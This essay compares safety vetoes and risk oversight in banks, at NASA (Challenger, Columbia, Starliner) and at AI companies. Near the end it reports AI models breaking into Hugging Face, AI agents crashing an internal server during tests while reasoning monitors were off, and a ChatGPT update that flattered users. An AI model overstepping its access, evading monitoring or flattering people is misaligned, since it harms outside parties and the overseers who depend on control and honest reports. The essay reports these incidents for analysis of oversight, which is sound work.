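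The bank was probably right to refuse these loans at either default rate. It earned a margin of about 1% a year and expected to lose about 31% of a loan of this kind if the borrower defaulted. If it had lent to 100 of the rejected borrowers and 15 had defaulted within two years, it would have lost the value of about 4.7 loans on them and earned the value of 1.7 loans on the other 85. If 10 had defaulted, it would have lost the value of 3.1 loans and earned the value of 1.8.

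Of every 100 rejected applicants, 85 to 90 would have kept up their payments for at least two years. Most of the rejections were therefore mistaken in hindsight, but as a whole they were still worthwhile because one default wiped out the margin that about 15 good loans earned in two years.

The risk managers may also have improved applications they never rejected. In his slides, Berg compares them to the devil's advocate, the Catholic official who argued against making someone a saint. The Church rarely rejected a candidate, but the official's presence was enough to make the supporters behave properly. Loan officers who knew a risk manager would read their applications may similarly have held back the worst ones.

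Robert DeYoung, who discussed the paper at a conference, wanted to know more about the costs. In the slides for that discussion, *Session on “Risk Management”*, DeYoung first asks why the bank didn't just change how it paid loan officers. DeYoung answers that paying by volume is efficient when the job is mainly to sell, so it may be best to let loan officers sell and pay someone else to weed out the mistakes.

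DeYoung also asked whether the rule would be worthwhile in a boom. The bank introduced it during a downturn, when many borrowers were defaulting, and may have had a good reason not to introduce it earlier. By the rough figures above, rejecting these applicants stops being profitable if fewer than about 6% of them would default within two years. The data also don't show how the rule affected the bank's earnings, its growth or the number of loan officers who left.

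### Loan officers who changed the data

A threshold that sends risky cases to a reviewer can fail if people can change which cases look risky. Some loan officers at the bank Berg studied altered an applicant's details after seeing that the loan would need approval. When Berg sorted loans by the officers' original entries instead, one estimate of the fall in defaults shrank from 3.3 to 2.9 percentage points and became less certain.

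Gaming of this kind can be worse when no person reviews the case. In *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013) studied 242,011 consumer loan applications at a European bank where a computer rated each applicant from 1 (best) to 24 (worst) and automatically rejected anyone rated worse than a cut-off. Loan officers couldn't overrule the computer, but they could change the data and ask for a new rating. They could earn a bonus of up to 25% of their salary, which depended on how much they lent and not on whether customers repaid.

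In January 2009 the bank tightened the cut-off from a rating of 14 to 11 without lowering its sales targets. Before the change, officers asked for an average of 2.1 ratings for applicants who first scored 14, which just passed, and 3.2 for those who first scored 15. After the change, the jump moved to the new cut-off, with an average of 1.9 ratings for applicants who first scored 11 and 2.8 for those who first scored 12.

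One applicant for a €4,000 loan received a failing rating of 12. The loan officer raised the applicant's recorded monthly income from €1,900 to €1,950 and cut their recorded debts from €23,000 to €10,000, which produced a passing rating of 11. The officer then changed the debts to €19,000, saw the application fail again, changed them back to €10,000 and made the loan.

Some loan officers must have been correcting honest mistakes, but that shouldn't make a loan more likely to default. Among loans that only just passed before January 2009, 12.2% of those that took more than two attempts defaulted within a year, compared with 7.1% of those that took one or two. Loans were also more likely to default when the officer made the changes quickly, or reduced the applicant's recorded debts and expenses. It was easier to leave out a debt than to invent income, because extra income needed supporting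 documents. In a later version of their paper, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020) estimate that the manipulation reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

Agarwal and Ben-David found a related problem at a bank that paid loan officers by volume. The officers persuaded existing applicants to borrow more, defaults rose, and the bank's credit model stopped predicting them. Human reviewers don't remove the temptation either. Berg's mortgage paper cites work by Brown and colleagues in which loan officers responded to risk managers' controls by exaggerating information that is hard to verify, such as their impressions of a borrower.

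A product team has the same opportunity if it can rerun a safety test or reword its answers to a risk questionnaire until it passes. In the consumer-loan study, an applicant's first rating helped to predict default, but the change between the first and last ratings did not. This suggests that a safety team should see every attempt and probably take the first one most seriously. The bank already had a complete record in one of its systems, but its risk staff had rarely used it, and most loan officers didn't know it existed.

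### Chief risk officers and risky derivatives

In the early 2000s, American regulators introduced policies to control risk-taking after a series of scandals, and many banks responded by appointing a chief risk officer. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) studied the derivatives held by 157 large banks between 1995 and 2010. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as a currency or a loan. Banks with a chief risk officer used more of the new and complex derivatives, some of which contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. They did not use more futures and forwards, which are older and safer, according to the University of Toronto, where Pernell worked.

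Pernell and colleagues suggest that risk officers had come to care about profit. Banks had paid less attention to risk managers during the boom of the 1990s, when disaster seemed unlikely. Pernell told the university that risk managers "played up their ability to maximize profits" to show that they were still valuable. They aimed for the highest return for the risk the bank was taking, and staying well below the bank's risk limits looked like a wasted opportunity. Pernell summarized this thinking to the American Sociological Association: "this margin for error didn't serve shareholders".

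Their other explanation is that the appointment made everyone else less careful. Psychologists call people's tendency to behave worse after doing something that makes them feel virtuous "moral licensing", and Pernell and colleagues call the equivalent in a company "organizational licensing". Once the bank had an executive in charge of risk, its trading desk managers may have felt less need to police their own risks. A safety veto may cause the same loss of care. However, we can't tell from a bank's derivatives holdings what its managers were thinking.

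Pernell and colleagues also argue that chief executives favoured the new derivatives when their pay rewarded risk-taking, and opposed them when they had large holdings in the bank that they couldn't easily sell.

The study is a useful warning, but it doesn't prove that risk officers caused the increase. A bank that planned to trade more derivatives had a good reason to appoint a risk officer first. Many Canadian banks also appointed chief risk officers before the crisis but had much less trouble with derivatives, which Pernell calls a puzzle.

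If risk officers did encourage the trading, that is some of the best evidence against making a safety team responsible for commercial value. The risk managers in Berg's study had no reason to want a larger loan book and made loans safer, whereas the chief risk officers in Pernell's account had adopted the goal of the people they were meant to restrain.

### Risk officers and committees required by law

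After the crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and the rules that followed required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board. Those with at least $50 billion also had to have a chief risk officer with relevant experience who reported directly to the chief executive and the committee.

*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that had to make these changes with banks that already complied. It measured risk mainly by how much a bank's share price moved from day to day. Risk fell after 2010 in both groups, but it fell no more at the 14 banks that had to set up a risk committee than at the 38 that already had one. Comparing banks just above and below the $10 billion threshold also showed no effect.

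Banks that had to appoint a chief risk officer became riskier than the others, by an estimated 23% of the median bank's risk. But this estimate is based on just four banks that had to appoint an officer and 19 that already had one, so one or two unusual banks could have produced it. In the journal version, Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2024) conclude only that there is no evidence that either requirement had an effect.

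The researchers offer two explanations. Banks may have appointed officers and committees without giving them any power. Or the new oversight may have worked, with some banks finding that they were taking too much risk and others that they could safely take more, so the changes cancelled out. *Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2023), a summary from Drexel University's LeBow College of Business, adds that the banks that stood to benefit may have made the changes before the law required them.

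Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, found that banks didn't become less risky when the law forced them to create a risk committee. Banks that had created one voluntarily were less risky, at least by some measures, and more clearly so if the committee's members knew a lot about risk. Interviews with committee chairs suggested that they actively monitored management instead of approving whatever it proposed, although the work that regulators required left them less time to do it.

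A bank that sets up an expert committee without being told to may be more careful in other ways, so the committee may explain little of the bank's better results. Balasubramanyan and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Hines and Peters, who concluded that the committees financial institutions formed voluntarily between 1994 and 2008 were largely symbolic.

JPMorgan had both a risk committee and a chief risk officer during its London Whale losses, as Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) pointed out. Having both therefore isn't enough to prevent such losses, though one case can't show that they are useless.

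### Banks where risk staff had more influence

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2013, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) tried to measure how much influence risk staff had at 74 large American banks. A bank scored higher if it had a chief risk officer, if that officer was among its five highest-paid executives, and if the officer's pay was closer to the chief executive's. It also scored higher if the directors overseeing risk had worked in banking and met often.

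Banks with high scores in 2006 entered the crisis with fewer risky mortgage securities and traded fewer derivatives. In 2007 and 2008 they had a smaller share of bad loans. Ellul and Yerramilli also followed the banks from 2000 to 2008 and found that a bank became less risky after its own score rose. An increase of one standard deviation, a common measure of how much scores vary, went with a fall of 0.62 standard deviations in tail risk. Tail risk here means how badly a bank's shares did on the stock market's worst days.

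Following the same bank over time rules out permanent differences between cautious and reckless banks as the explanation. But a bank that becomes more cautious might pay its risk officer more and cut its risks at the same time, without either causing the other. Ellul and Yerramilli used statistical methods to allow for this and still found that stronger risk functions went with lower risk. This makes their result more convincing, but Berg's is better evidence of cause and effect because a new rule suddenly applied to some loans and not others.

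Two further studies suggest that a risk manager's status and access to the board matter. Ellul and Yerramilli cite work by Keys and colleagues, who found that mortgages defaulted less often at lenders where the risk manager received a larger share of the top executives' pay. According to Balasubramanyan and colleagues, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid found in 2012 that bank shares did better in 2007 and 2008 if the chief risk officer reported to the board, while having a risk committee made no difference. An officer who reports to the board can presumably take objections to the chief executive's plans directly to it.

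A risk officer can have a large salary, and the status that goes with it, without earning more when the bank takes more risk. So the evidence on pay doesn't necessarily conflict with the idea that safety staff should have weak financial incentives.

### A decision right compared with a title

These results are easier to reconcile if we look at what the risk staff could do and what they wanted.

| Study | What the risk staff had | What the researchers found |
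|---|---|---|
| Berg | The final decision on each riskier mortgage, and no reward for lending more | Defaults fell by more than half |
| Ellul and Yerramilli | High pay and an active, experienced board committee | Lower risk and fewer bad loans |
| Stulz and colleagues | A board committee, either voluntary or required by law | Lower risk only where the committee was voluntary |
| Balasubramanyan and colleagues | A title or committee required by law | No reliable effect on risk |
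| Pernell and colleagues | An executive title, often with the goal of raising returns | More use of new derivatives |

Berg's risk managers were fairly junior, but a mortgage above the line needed their approval. Dodd-Frank gave chief risk officers a senior title and access to the board, but none of the requirements that Balasubramanyan and colleagues list lets them stop a transaction. A company that wants a safety team to change decisions should therefore probably start by specifying which decisions need the team's agreement. A senior post may help, but mainly if its holder has real influence and doesn't gain from the risks.

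Another interpretation is possible. Berg measured what risk managers were trying to prevent, in tens of thousands of loans. Most of the other researchers had to judge a whole bank by its share price, which depends on interest rates, the economy and much else that no risk officer controls. A chief risk officer could prevent several bad decisions a year without visibly affecting the share price. None of these studies compares chief risk officers who have a veto with those who don't, which would be a more direct test.

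### How much of this applies to AI launches

Berg could measure the risk managers' effect because mortgages default fairly often. About 900 of the 31,603 loans in the study defaulted within two years. Suppose a safety veto halves the chance that an AI launch causes a catastrophe, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. Researchers would need about 47,000 launches with a veto and another 47,000 without one to have an 80% chance of detecting this improvement. The safety team would have the same difficulty learning from experience. A risk manager who misjudges old houses will see some of those loans fail, but a safety officer who misjudges a catastrophic risk may never find out, or may find out only when the catastrophe happens.

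The bank also bore most of the loss when a borrower defaulted, so it had good reason to employ risk managers who could recognise bad loans and to choose a sensible acceptance rate. An AI company that would pay for only a small part of the damage from an accident has less reason to do either, and would probably set its acceptance rate for launches too high.

An expected acceptance rate also works badly when there are few decisions. A risk manager who handles hundreds of applications can reject one in five without knowing in advance which ones. If an AI company has five major launches a year, an 80% acceptance rate means stopping one. A safety team that blocked a launch in March would be under pressure to approve the other four, even if two of them were dangerous.

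A safety team would also face more pressure from executives than the bank's risk team did. The average mortgage that needed approval was for about €139,000, so no single rejection mattered much to the bank, and the loan officer could move on to another customer. The chief executive of an AI company is much more likely to intervene if the safety team blocks the year's most important product.

The bank evidence is more relevant to the many smaller decisions that technology companies make, such as whether to release an update or give a customer access to a restricted feature. A company could copy Berg's method by giving each update a risk score, requiring the safety team's approval above a certain score, and counting the complaints, data leaks and other incidents over the next six months. By comparing updates just above and just below that score, it could find out whether the safety team prevents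 harm and whether product teams become careless when they expect a review. The company would learn little about the team's ability to foresee a catastrophe, because people who are good at spotting familiar faults may not recognise a danger that nobody has seen before.

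## NASA's attempt at an independent safety authority

NASA tried to give engineers the same independence over a few very dangerous decisions that banks gave risk managers over thousands of small ones. It did so after losing the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia in accidents that some of its engineers or contractors had worried about beforehand. The Columbia investigators told NASA to create a safety authority with no responsibility for schedule or cost. NASA planned one but soon revised the plan, and has used a milder arrangement ever since.

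### The night before Challenger

On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Forecasters expected a freezing night, and the engineers thought the cold would stiffen the rubber seals in the boosters' joints and let hot gas escape. On the coldest earlier launch, when the seals were at about 53°F, more gas had leaked past the first seal than on any other flight. Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended waiting until the seals were at least that warm.

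George Hardy, a senior manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, said Thiokol's advice appalled him but that he wouldn't launch against it. Thiokol therefore had something close to a veto. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, challenged the evidence, pointing out that a seal had also leaked on a warm day and that NASA had never set a minimum temperature for the seals.

Thiokol's staff left the call to talk privately for about half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch again. A senior executive, Jerald Mason, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund and three other executives reversed the recommendation without polling the engineers. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people aboard died.

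A contractor normally had to show that its hardware was ready to fly. Boisjoly testified that the engineers were instead expected to prove that it wasn't, which they couldn't do because nobody had launched a shuttle in such cold. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their advice to accommodate a major customer. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later argued instead that the managers were applying NASA's usual standards of evidence and that the engineers' charts were weak. If she is right, more honest managers wouldn't have been enough to prevent the accident.

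Nobody from NASA's safety staff was on the call, and the officials who gave the final go-ahead never heard about the objection. The engineers could not appeal over the managers who had rejected their advice. Thiokol's veto was also held by executives who had to think about the company's contract, and they withdrew it as soon as NASA pushed back.

### What the Columbia investigators wanted

After foam hit Columbia's wing in January 2003, engineers again had to prove that the shuttle was in danger. They asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, which might have provided that proof, but managers didn't pursue the request. Columbia broke up during reentry, killing its crew of seven.

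The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) recommended an independent Technical Engineering Authority (R7.5-1). The authority would set the shuttle's technical standards, and only it could waive them. It would also run the systems for reporting hazards, decide what counted as an anomalous event, and independently verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have "no connection to or responsibility for schedule or program cost".

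The power over waivers is an approval right, and the power to classify anomalies may matter as much, though it is less obvious. Managers had come to treat foam strikes as a maintenance problem, and the board wanted such judgements made by people who were not responsible for meeting a launch date.

The board accepted schedules outside the safety authority. It called deadlines "an important management tool" and asked managers to make sure they understood any extra risk they took to meet one. The programme's managers would still weigh cost and time, but only among options that met the authority's standards. This is close to a limit rule, with the limits controlled by people who don't benefit from loosening them.

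The board also didn't require NASA to set up the authority before flying again, only to have a detailed plan for it.

### The Navy programmes the board admired

The board cited two Navy programmes as models. One was SUBSAFE, the submarine safety programme the Navy started after the USS Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. SUBSAFE divides power between three groups. A technical authority decides which designs and repairs are acceptable. The programme manager chooses among them and can pick the cheapest, but can't approve others to save money. Separate safety and quality staff check the work.

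The other was Naval Reactors, which is responsible for the Navy's nuclear propulsion and has never had a reactor accident. Its director serves for eight years, longer than most people who might want a favour stay in their jobs. Managers are expected to examine a technical question critically themselves if nobody offers a minority opinion. By 2003 the programme had taught the lessons of Challenger to more than 5,000 of its own people.

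Naval Reactors both designs the reactors and answers for their safety, so it lacks SUBSAFE's separation of powers, although it is independent of the commanders who want ships at sea. Its record therefore supports technical independence from a product's users more than it supports a separate safety team. Both programmes look after many similar vessels over decades, whereas NASA had a handful of shuttles that it was still learning to fly.

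### How the authority might fail

Under a March 2005 plan, NASA would give authority over particular systems to engineers called technical warrant holders. Other engineers, called trusted agents, would help them while still working on projects. NASA asked a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) how it could tell whether the arrangement was working.

*Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems* (Dulac, Leveson and colleagues, 2005) identified four ways NASA's independent safety authority could fail. It could approve unsafe decisions (wrongful releases), forbid safe ones (wrongful blocks), take too long, or make good decisions that had too little effect on how NASA built and flew its spacecraft. The last two failures could happen even if every judgement was correct. The researchers also expected that an overcautious or slow authority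 would lose support within NASA, which would make its good decisions easier to ignore.

They then went through the duties of everyone involved and asked how each could go wrong. For example, the chief engineer had to maintain technical standards. *Demonstration of a New Dynamic Approach to Risk Analysis for NASA's Constellation* (Dulac, Owens and colleagues, 2007) explains that NASA might never write those standards, might write bad ones, might weaken them under outside pressure, or might fail to update them as conditions changed. The final list had 250 risks, and the researchers thought most were important.

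The MIT group also recommended that technical decisions about safety be independent of cost and schedule. The final decision should openly consider both, but the person judging whether the hardware was safe should not weigh them. The programme would still need the responsible engineer's approval before carrying out any technical decision that affected safety.

### Two hundred simulated histories

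The researchers built a computer simulation of the shuttle programme to find out which risks mattered most. It tracked quantities that affect one another over time, such as the launch rate, the experience of the safety staff and managers' belief that all was well.

In an early, simple version of the model, successful launches raise expectations, so NASA tries to launch more often, while solving problems makes people complacent. Both lead NASA to cut back its safety work. Accidents usually take years to happen, so the cuts look harmless and NASA makes more of them. Risk builds up unnoticed until there is an accident. In this model, safety needs the closest scrutiny when the programme seems most successful.

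The full model joined nine smaller ones, which the researchers had tested separately. They based it on interviews, accident reports, books and Leveson's long experience with NASA. They ran it 200 times, randomly raising or lowering their assumptions about the authority, such as its resources, by up to 30%.

In more than 75% of the runs, the authority kept risk low for a long time. In these runs, it quickly became effective and credible. It then declined somewhat as people began to see safety as a solved problem and moved money elsewhere, but it never collapsed.

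In the other runs, the authority had too few staff, too little money or too little power over operations. After a promising start it lost its credibility, and serious accidents became frequent. NASA responded by spending more on safety analysis, but by then the authority had lost too much standing to make use of it. Only the authority could grant waivers, and its overwhelmed staff issued large numbers of them so that the shuttle could keep flying.

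The number of waivers would have been a poor warning sign, because waivers piled up only after risk had begun to rise. The number of problems under investigation rose earlier. Staff could work faster for a while, but then they cut corners and eventually couldn't keep up. The researchers thought the best sign might be whether the authority could still recruit NASA's most respected engineers, since employees know which jobs matter.

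They also found a weakness in the plan. The warrant holders had their own managers and budgets, but the trusted agents also answered to projects, and much of the safety analysis came from people outside the authority. Even independent warrant holders could therefore depend on information from engineers who were under pressure to launch.

These findings come from a model, not from observing a real authority. The 75% is a share of simulated runs, not the probability that NASA's plan would succeed, and a different range of assumptions would have changed it. In an earlier test, the researchers had represented an independent authority partly by assuming better safety reviews and more powerful safety staff, so the drop in risk isn't surprising. The runs also covered 1,000 months, or about 83 years, while the shuttle flew for 30. The simulation is more useful for explaining how an authority could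 lose its influence than for predicting whether it would.

The MIT group later built a model of NASA's plans to return to the Moon, with help from 44 NASA employees. In the simulation, giving safety staff more influence and power made the spacecraft much safer and had a slightly negative effect on cost and schedule.

### What NASA has now

NASA began changing the plan within months, so nobody can check the simulation against the authority it described. A revised procedure, in force from 2007, created three technical authorities: one for engineering, one for safety and mission assurance, and one for health and medicine. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* present this as a way to carry out R7.5-1.

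A technical authority's rulings on its own requirements are still binding. Under NASA's *Waiver FAQs*, a programme that doesn't get the waiver it wants can accept the ruling, withdraw its request or appeal. An appeal goes to more senior people on both the technical and programme sides. The programme can't overrule the engineers on its own, but people responsible for the schedule take part in the review.

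The revised arrangement also brought the technical authority closer to project management. According to NASA's *Technical Authority Process*, a programme or project manager sometimes had to approve the engineer appointed as technical authority. That engineer could also manage the project's systems engineering. NASA thought this was compatible with the principle that people can't grade their own work, which seems optimistic when the engineer is also helping to finish the project on time.

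Under NASA's governance handbook (2020, later amended), the technical authorities have funding independent of the programmes, but the programme manager is "still ultimately responsible" for both safety and success. The board's idea remains in the form of limits on a manager who weighs all the considerations.

NASA employees who disagree with an important decision can raise a formal dissent. The technical authorities guide it through the process, according to NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023). The two sides first write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their reasons, then present them together to the next level of management. A dissenter who is still unhappy can appeal as far as NASA's Administrator, the head of the agency. Anyone who rejects the dissent has to explain why to the dissenter and to the managers above.

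This process would have helped in 1986, when the objection never reached the officials who approved the launch. It does less to ease the dissenter's burden of proof, since a dissent must have a clear and sound rationale and can't rest on "vague or unyielding opposition". That requirement is reasonable, but Thiokol's engineers had a strong suspicion and thin data, which a manager in a hurry could easily have called vague. The handbook's steps also don't include holding a launch until the appeal is over, although a NASA centre director can ask for a faster hearing.

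### Bringing Starliner home empty

In June 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule took two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the International Space Station on a test flight that was supposed to last eight to 14 days. Five thrusters failed as the capsule approached the station, and for a time it couldn't move forward. Controllers and crew recovered four of the thrusters and docked. NASA then had to decide whether the astronauts should come home in Starliner.

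Tests showed that a Teflon part in the thrusters swelled when it got hot and blocked the propellant, but engineers couldn't tell how much use would make the thrusters fail during the return. On August 24 NASA decided to bring Starliner back without its crew, although Boeing had said publicly that it was confident in the capsule. NASA based the decision on this uncertainty, without proof that the thrusters would fail, as the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had wanted it to do in 1986.

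The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?* (2024) reports that officials described the decision as unanimous. Russ DeLoach, NASA's head of safety, said he had been concentrating on "combating organizational silence", even if hearing everyone out made NASA slower. Formal dissents had been rumoured, but officials said earlier in August that there was no decision yet to dissent from. Because the decision was unanimous, it provided little evidence of how well an appeal would have worked.

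Refusing was also much easier than in 1986. Starliner was docked safely, so NASA had weeks to run tests, and a SpaceX capsule could bring the astronauts home. NASA still had to take two other astronauts off a SpaceX flight to free seats for Wilmore and Williams, who stayed in orbit until March 2025.

Starliner landed safely in September with no crew aboard, but on the way down another thruster failed, in the part of the capsule where the crew would have sat. Investigators later wrote that a crew would have died if the thruster's one remaining backup had also failed. NASA's caution was reasonable despite the safe landing.

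### The investigation of 2026

NASA's outside safety advisers, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, at first commended its handling of the flight (Tribou, 2025, *Watchdog panel's annual NASA safety report reveals new Boeing Starliner issue*). But in February 2026 NASA published a 312-page investigation that was much more critical. Its section on how people had made decisions drew on 66 interviews.

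*We failed them* (The Space Review, 2026) reports that some staff felt NASA had to show Starliner was unsafe, instead of Boeing having to show it was safe. In their view, the burden of proof had shifted again, 38 years after Challenger. Some thought that leaders at NASA and Boeing were lobbying for the capsule rather than analysing it, and one person compared arguing the other side to "pushing a rock uphill". The investigators wrote that leaders "consistently conveyed a position of risk acceptance" (quoted in Roberto, 2026).

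The formal route for dissent didn't seem to help much either. Roulette reported that one official told the investigators there "wasn't a clear path for conflict resolution between the teams". SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026) lists overlapping roles and unclear decision authority among the investigation's findings. A right to appeal to the next level of management is hard to use when people can't tell which level is making the decision.

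NASA still made the cautious choice, and the technical staff may have won the argument despite the bad meetings. The thruster problem may also have been too serious for anyone to approve a crewed return. The published interviews don't establish how much the technical authorities contributed.

They didn't prevent the launch. Thrusters had failed on both of Starliner's earlier uncrewed flights, and NASA accepted the risk of more failures without determining whether the thrusters would get hotter than their tests had allowed for. The capsule also lacked the backup that NASA required for the engine burn that brings it out of orbit. SpaceQ notes that this flaw dated from early development, but nobody identified it until preparations for the crewed launch, so engineers had no chance to refuse a waiver for it before then.

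Part of the reason was the contract. Jared Isaacman, who became NASA's Administrator after the flight, wrote in *Message from Jared Isaacman* (2026) that NASA had deliberately left much of the work to Boeing and so lacked the knowledge "to confidently certify a human-rated spacecraft". He was describing an agency that could formally reject the capsule but had too little real authority over the decision.

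The programme was also under pressure to launch. For 41 of the 60 months before the crewed flight, it was within six months of a planned launch date. Witnesses routinely told the investigators that the programme's managers could succeed only if Starliner flew.

NASA admitted that its wish for two companies able to carry astronauts had influenced engineering and operational decisions. Having two was a legitimate public purpose, and the second spacecraft let Wilmore and Williams come home safely. But the wish also made people want a particular answer about Starliner. NASA has no stockholders, and this bias came from its mission rather than from profit, so a mission-only rule wouldn't have protected NASA from it.

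Formally declaring a mishap or a "high visibility close call" soon after docking would have given NASA's safety office more responsibility for the investigation, according to *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*. NASA didn't declare one, even though Isaacman says the financial loss was a hundred times the threshold for the most serious kind of mishap. Concern for the programme's reputation influenced that choice, and the programme at first investigated itself. The Columbia board had wanted people with no stake in the schedule to make this kind of judgement. NASA finally declared the mishap in February 2026 and reported the same month that the advisory panel wanted such declarations made promptly in future.

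In May 2026, Isaacman gave the engineering authority to the Associate Administrator, one of NASA's most senior officials, who also becomes its chief engineer (Isaacman, 2026, *A Message From Administrator Jared Isaacman*). The directorates that run missions now report straight to the Administrator. Isaacman argues that this makes the Associate Administrator more objective and fits the Columbia board's conclusions, which is partly fair, since the chief engineer won't be running the missions. But the Associate Administrator is also supposed to empower the technical authorities with a bias towards achieving NASA's goals with "rigorous impatience", which is an odd instruction for an office that the board wanted to keep away from the schedule.

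Isaacman also ordered a 60-day review of how to strengthen the technical authorities while preserving their independence, including whether to add one for the people who operate missions. A dissenter's last appeal still goes to the Administrator, who now supervises those missions directly.

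## What happened when safety objections met launch plans at AI companies

AI companies publish very little about their internal arguments over launches, whereas NASA eventually published a detailed account of how its staff had argued over Starliner. Outsiders mostly learn of the AI companies' arguments from leaks, court testimony and company announcements. In the cases that have become public, employees who objected without an executive's support usually lost. Launches stopped when executives agreed with the objection or had raised it themselves.

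### Disputes before 2026

In early 2023, Google was hurrying to release Bard, a chatbot meant to compete with ChatGPT. Members of the team that reviewed its AI products for ethical risks wrote that Bard could cause harm and wasn't ready. In April, Bloomberg reported that the team's leader, Jen Gennai, had overruled them. Gennai replied that a group of senior leaders had seen the reviewers' concerns and approved only a limited, experimental launch. In both accounts, the reviewers could advise against the launch but not stop it.

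Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve major releases of their shared technology. Around the end of 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 on some Bing users in India without the board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the tests to the New York Times in 2024. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used the model, then confirmed it. The approval requirement didn't prevent the tests because Microsoft ran Bing and could start them without asking the board.

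In May 2024 OpenAI released GPT-4o after giving its safety testers about a week. Employees told the Washington Post that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners, but admitted the launch was stressful for its staff. The testers had little time to find a reason to object, so the company didn't need to overrule them.

The best-documented early case is an April 2025 update to ChatGPT, because OpenAI published an account of its own mistake. Some expert testers had said the new version felt slightly off, but it did well in standard tests and users in a trial liked it, so OpenAI released it. The update flattered people and encouraged their doubts and impulses, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The company said the launch had been the wrong call and promised to block future launches over testers' impressions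 like these, even when test and trial results were good.

Other claims have weaker support. Courthouse News reported that during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026, former directors and an employee said they had raised concerns about the company's safety processes. Musk's lawyer alleged that Sam Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. According to Piedmont Exedra, an expert on nonprofits who was asked to assume the allegation was true said a board couldn't accept such conduct.

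When Meta automated most of its risk reviews in 2025, it left fewer occasions for anyone to object at all.

### Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos

Anthropic let only selected partners use Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding flaws in software, until it made models of this class generally available in June 2026. This is the clearest case of a company restricting a very valuable product.

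No internal dispute over this decision has become public. Dario Amodei has since defended it, so the people with formal power seem to have wanted the restriction. We therefore can't tell from this case whether a safety officer could have forced the restriction on unwilling leaders.

Anthropic also had a selfish reason to be careful, because its customers and the government would have blamed it if criminals had used Mythos to attack hospitals or banks.

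### Two delays at OpenAI's committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, is the most likely example of a body that has used formal power to slow a launch. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified at the Musk trial in May 2026 that it had twice "formally requested a delay of models". Lopatto and Field (2026), who followed the trial for The Verge, reported the same two requests. Kolter also said that the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority, according to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain.

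Kolter said that on many other occasions the committee delayed a model by asking for more information before its "final review". These delays may be more important than the two formal requests, because if a launch has to wait for the final review, the committee can delay it by asking a question, without refusing anything. It is unclear whether every model gets such a review.

Kolter's testimony was sworn, which makes it better evidence than a press release, but he was describing the success of a committee he chairs. The public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The committee's remit runs from models that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that harm people's mental health, according to Fortune (2025), so the delays could have been about either kind of problem.

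The lack of pushback is also ambiguous. Executives may have given way because they knew the committee could halt the launch anyway, which is how a strong veto should work. Or the committee may have asked only for minor delays, such as another week to finish a test, which most executives would grant even to an adviser with no power.

### The dispute over the Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team had no veto, but it assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the company's models broke into Hugging Face. An OpenAI spokesperson disputed this in an update to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team."

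Both sides describe much the same arrangement, in which separate senior staff are responsible for different dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. OpenAI says they all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The two sides disagree mainly about whether these staff still form a team.

The team had been unstable for some time. OpenAI moved its first head, Aleksander Mądry, to other work in July 2024, and his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had left the role by April 2025. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported that preparedness work was by then spread across several teams. Kolter still listed a preparedness team among OpenAI's safety groups in May 2026. Its most recent head, Dylan Scandinaro, joined from Anthropic in February 2026 and moved to research on self-improving AI about five months later.

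There is a reasonable case for the change. Specialists who sit with the engineers building a model may notice problems earlier, and people may be more likely to act on a warning from a colleague than on a report from another department. But TNW points out that no single team now sees all of a model's risks. The cyber and biology specialists might each find a model acceptable even though its combination of abilities is dangerous.

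OpenAI slowed its next model in early August, after the reported break-up, so it could still hold back a model without the old arrangement. It hasn't said who decided to slow the model.

### Training pauses after the break-in

OpenAI reacted differently to warning signs before and after the Hugging Face break-in became public. In late June, its responders let the tests continue. Not For Private Gain reports that when the company's AI agents crashed an internal server on July 4, OpenAI patched the server and resumed the tests three days later. The monitors that read the models' written reasoning weren't running on those tests.

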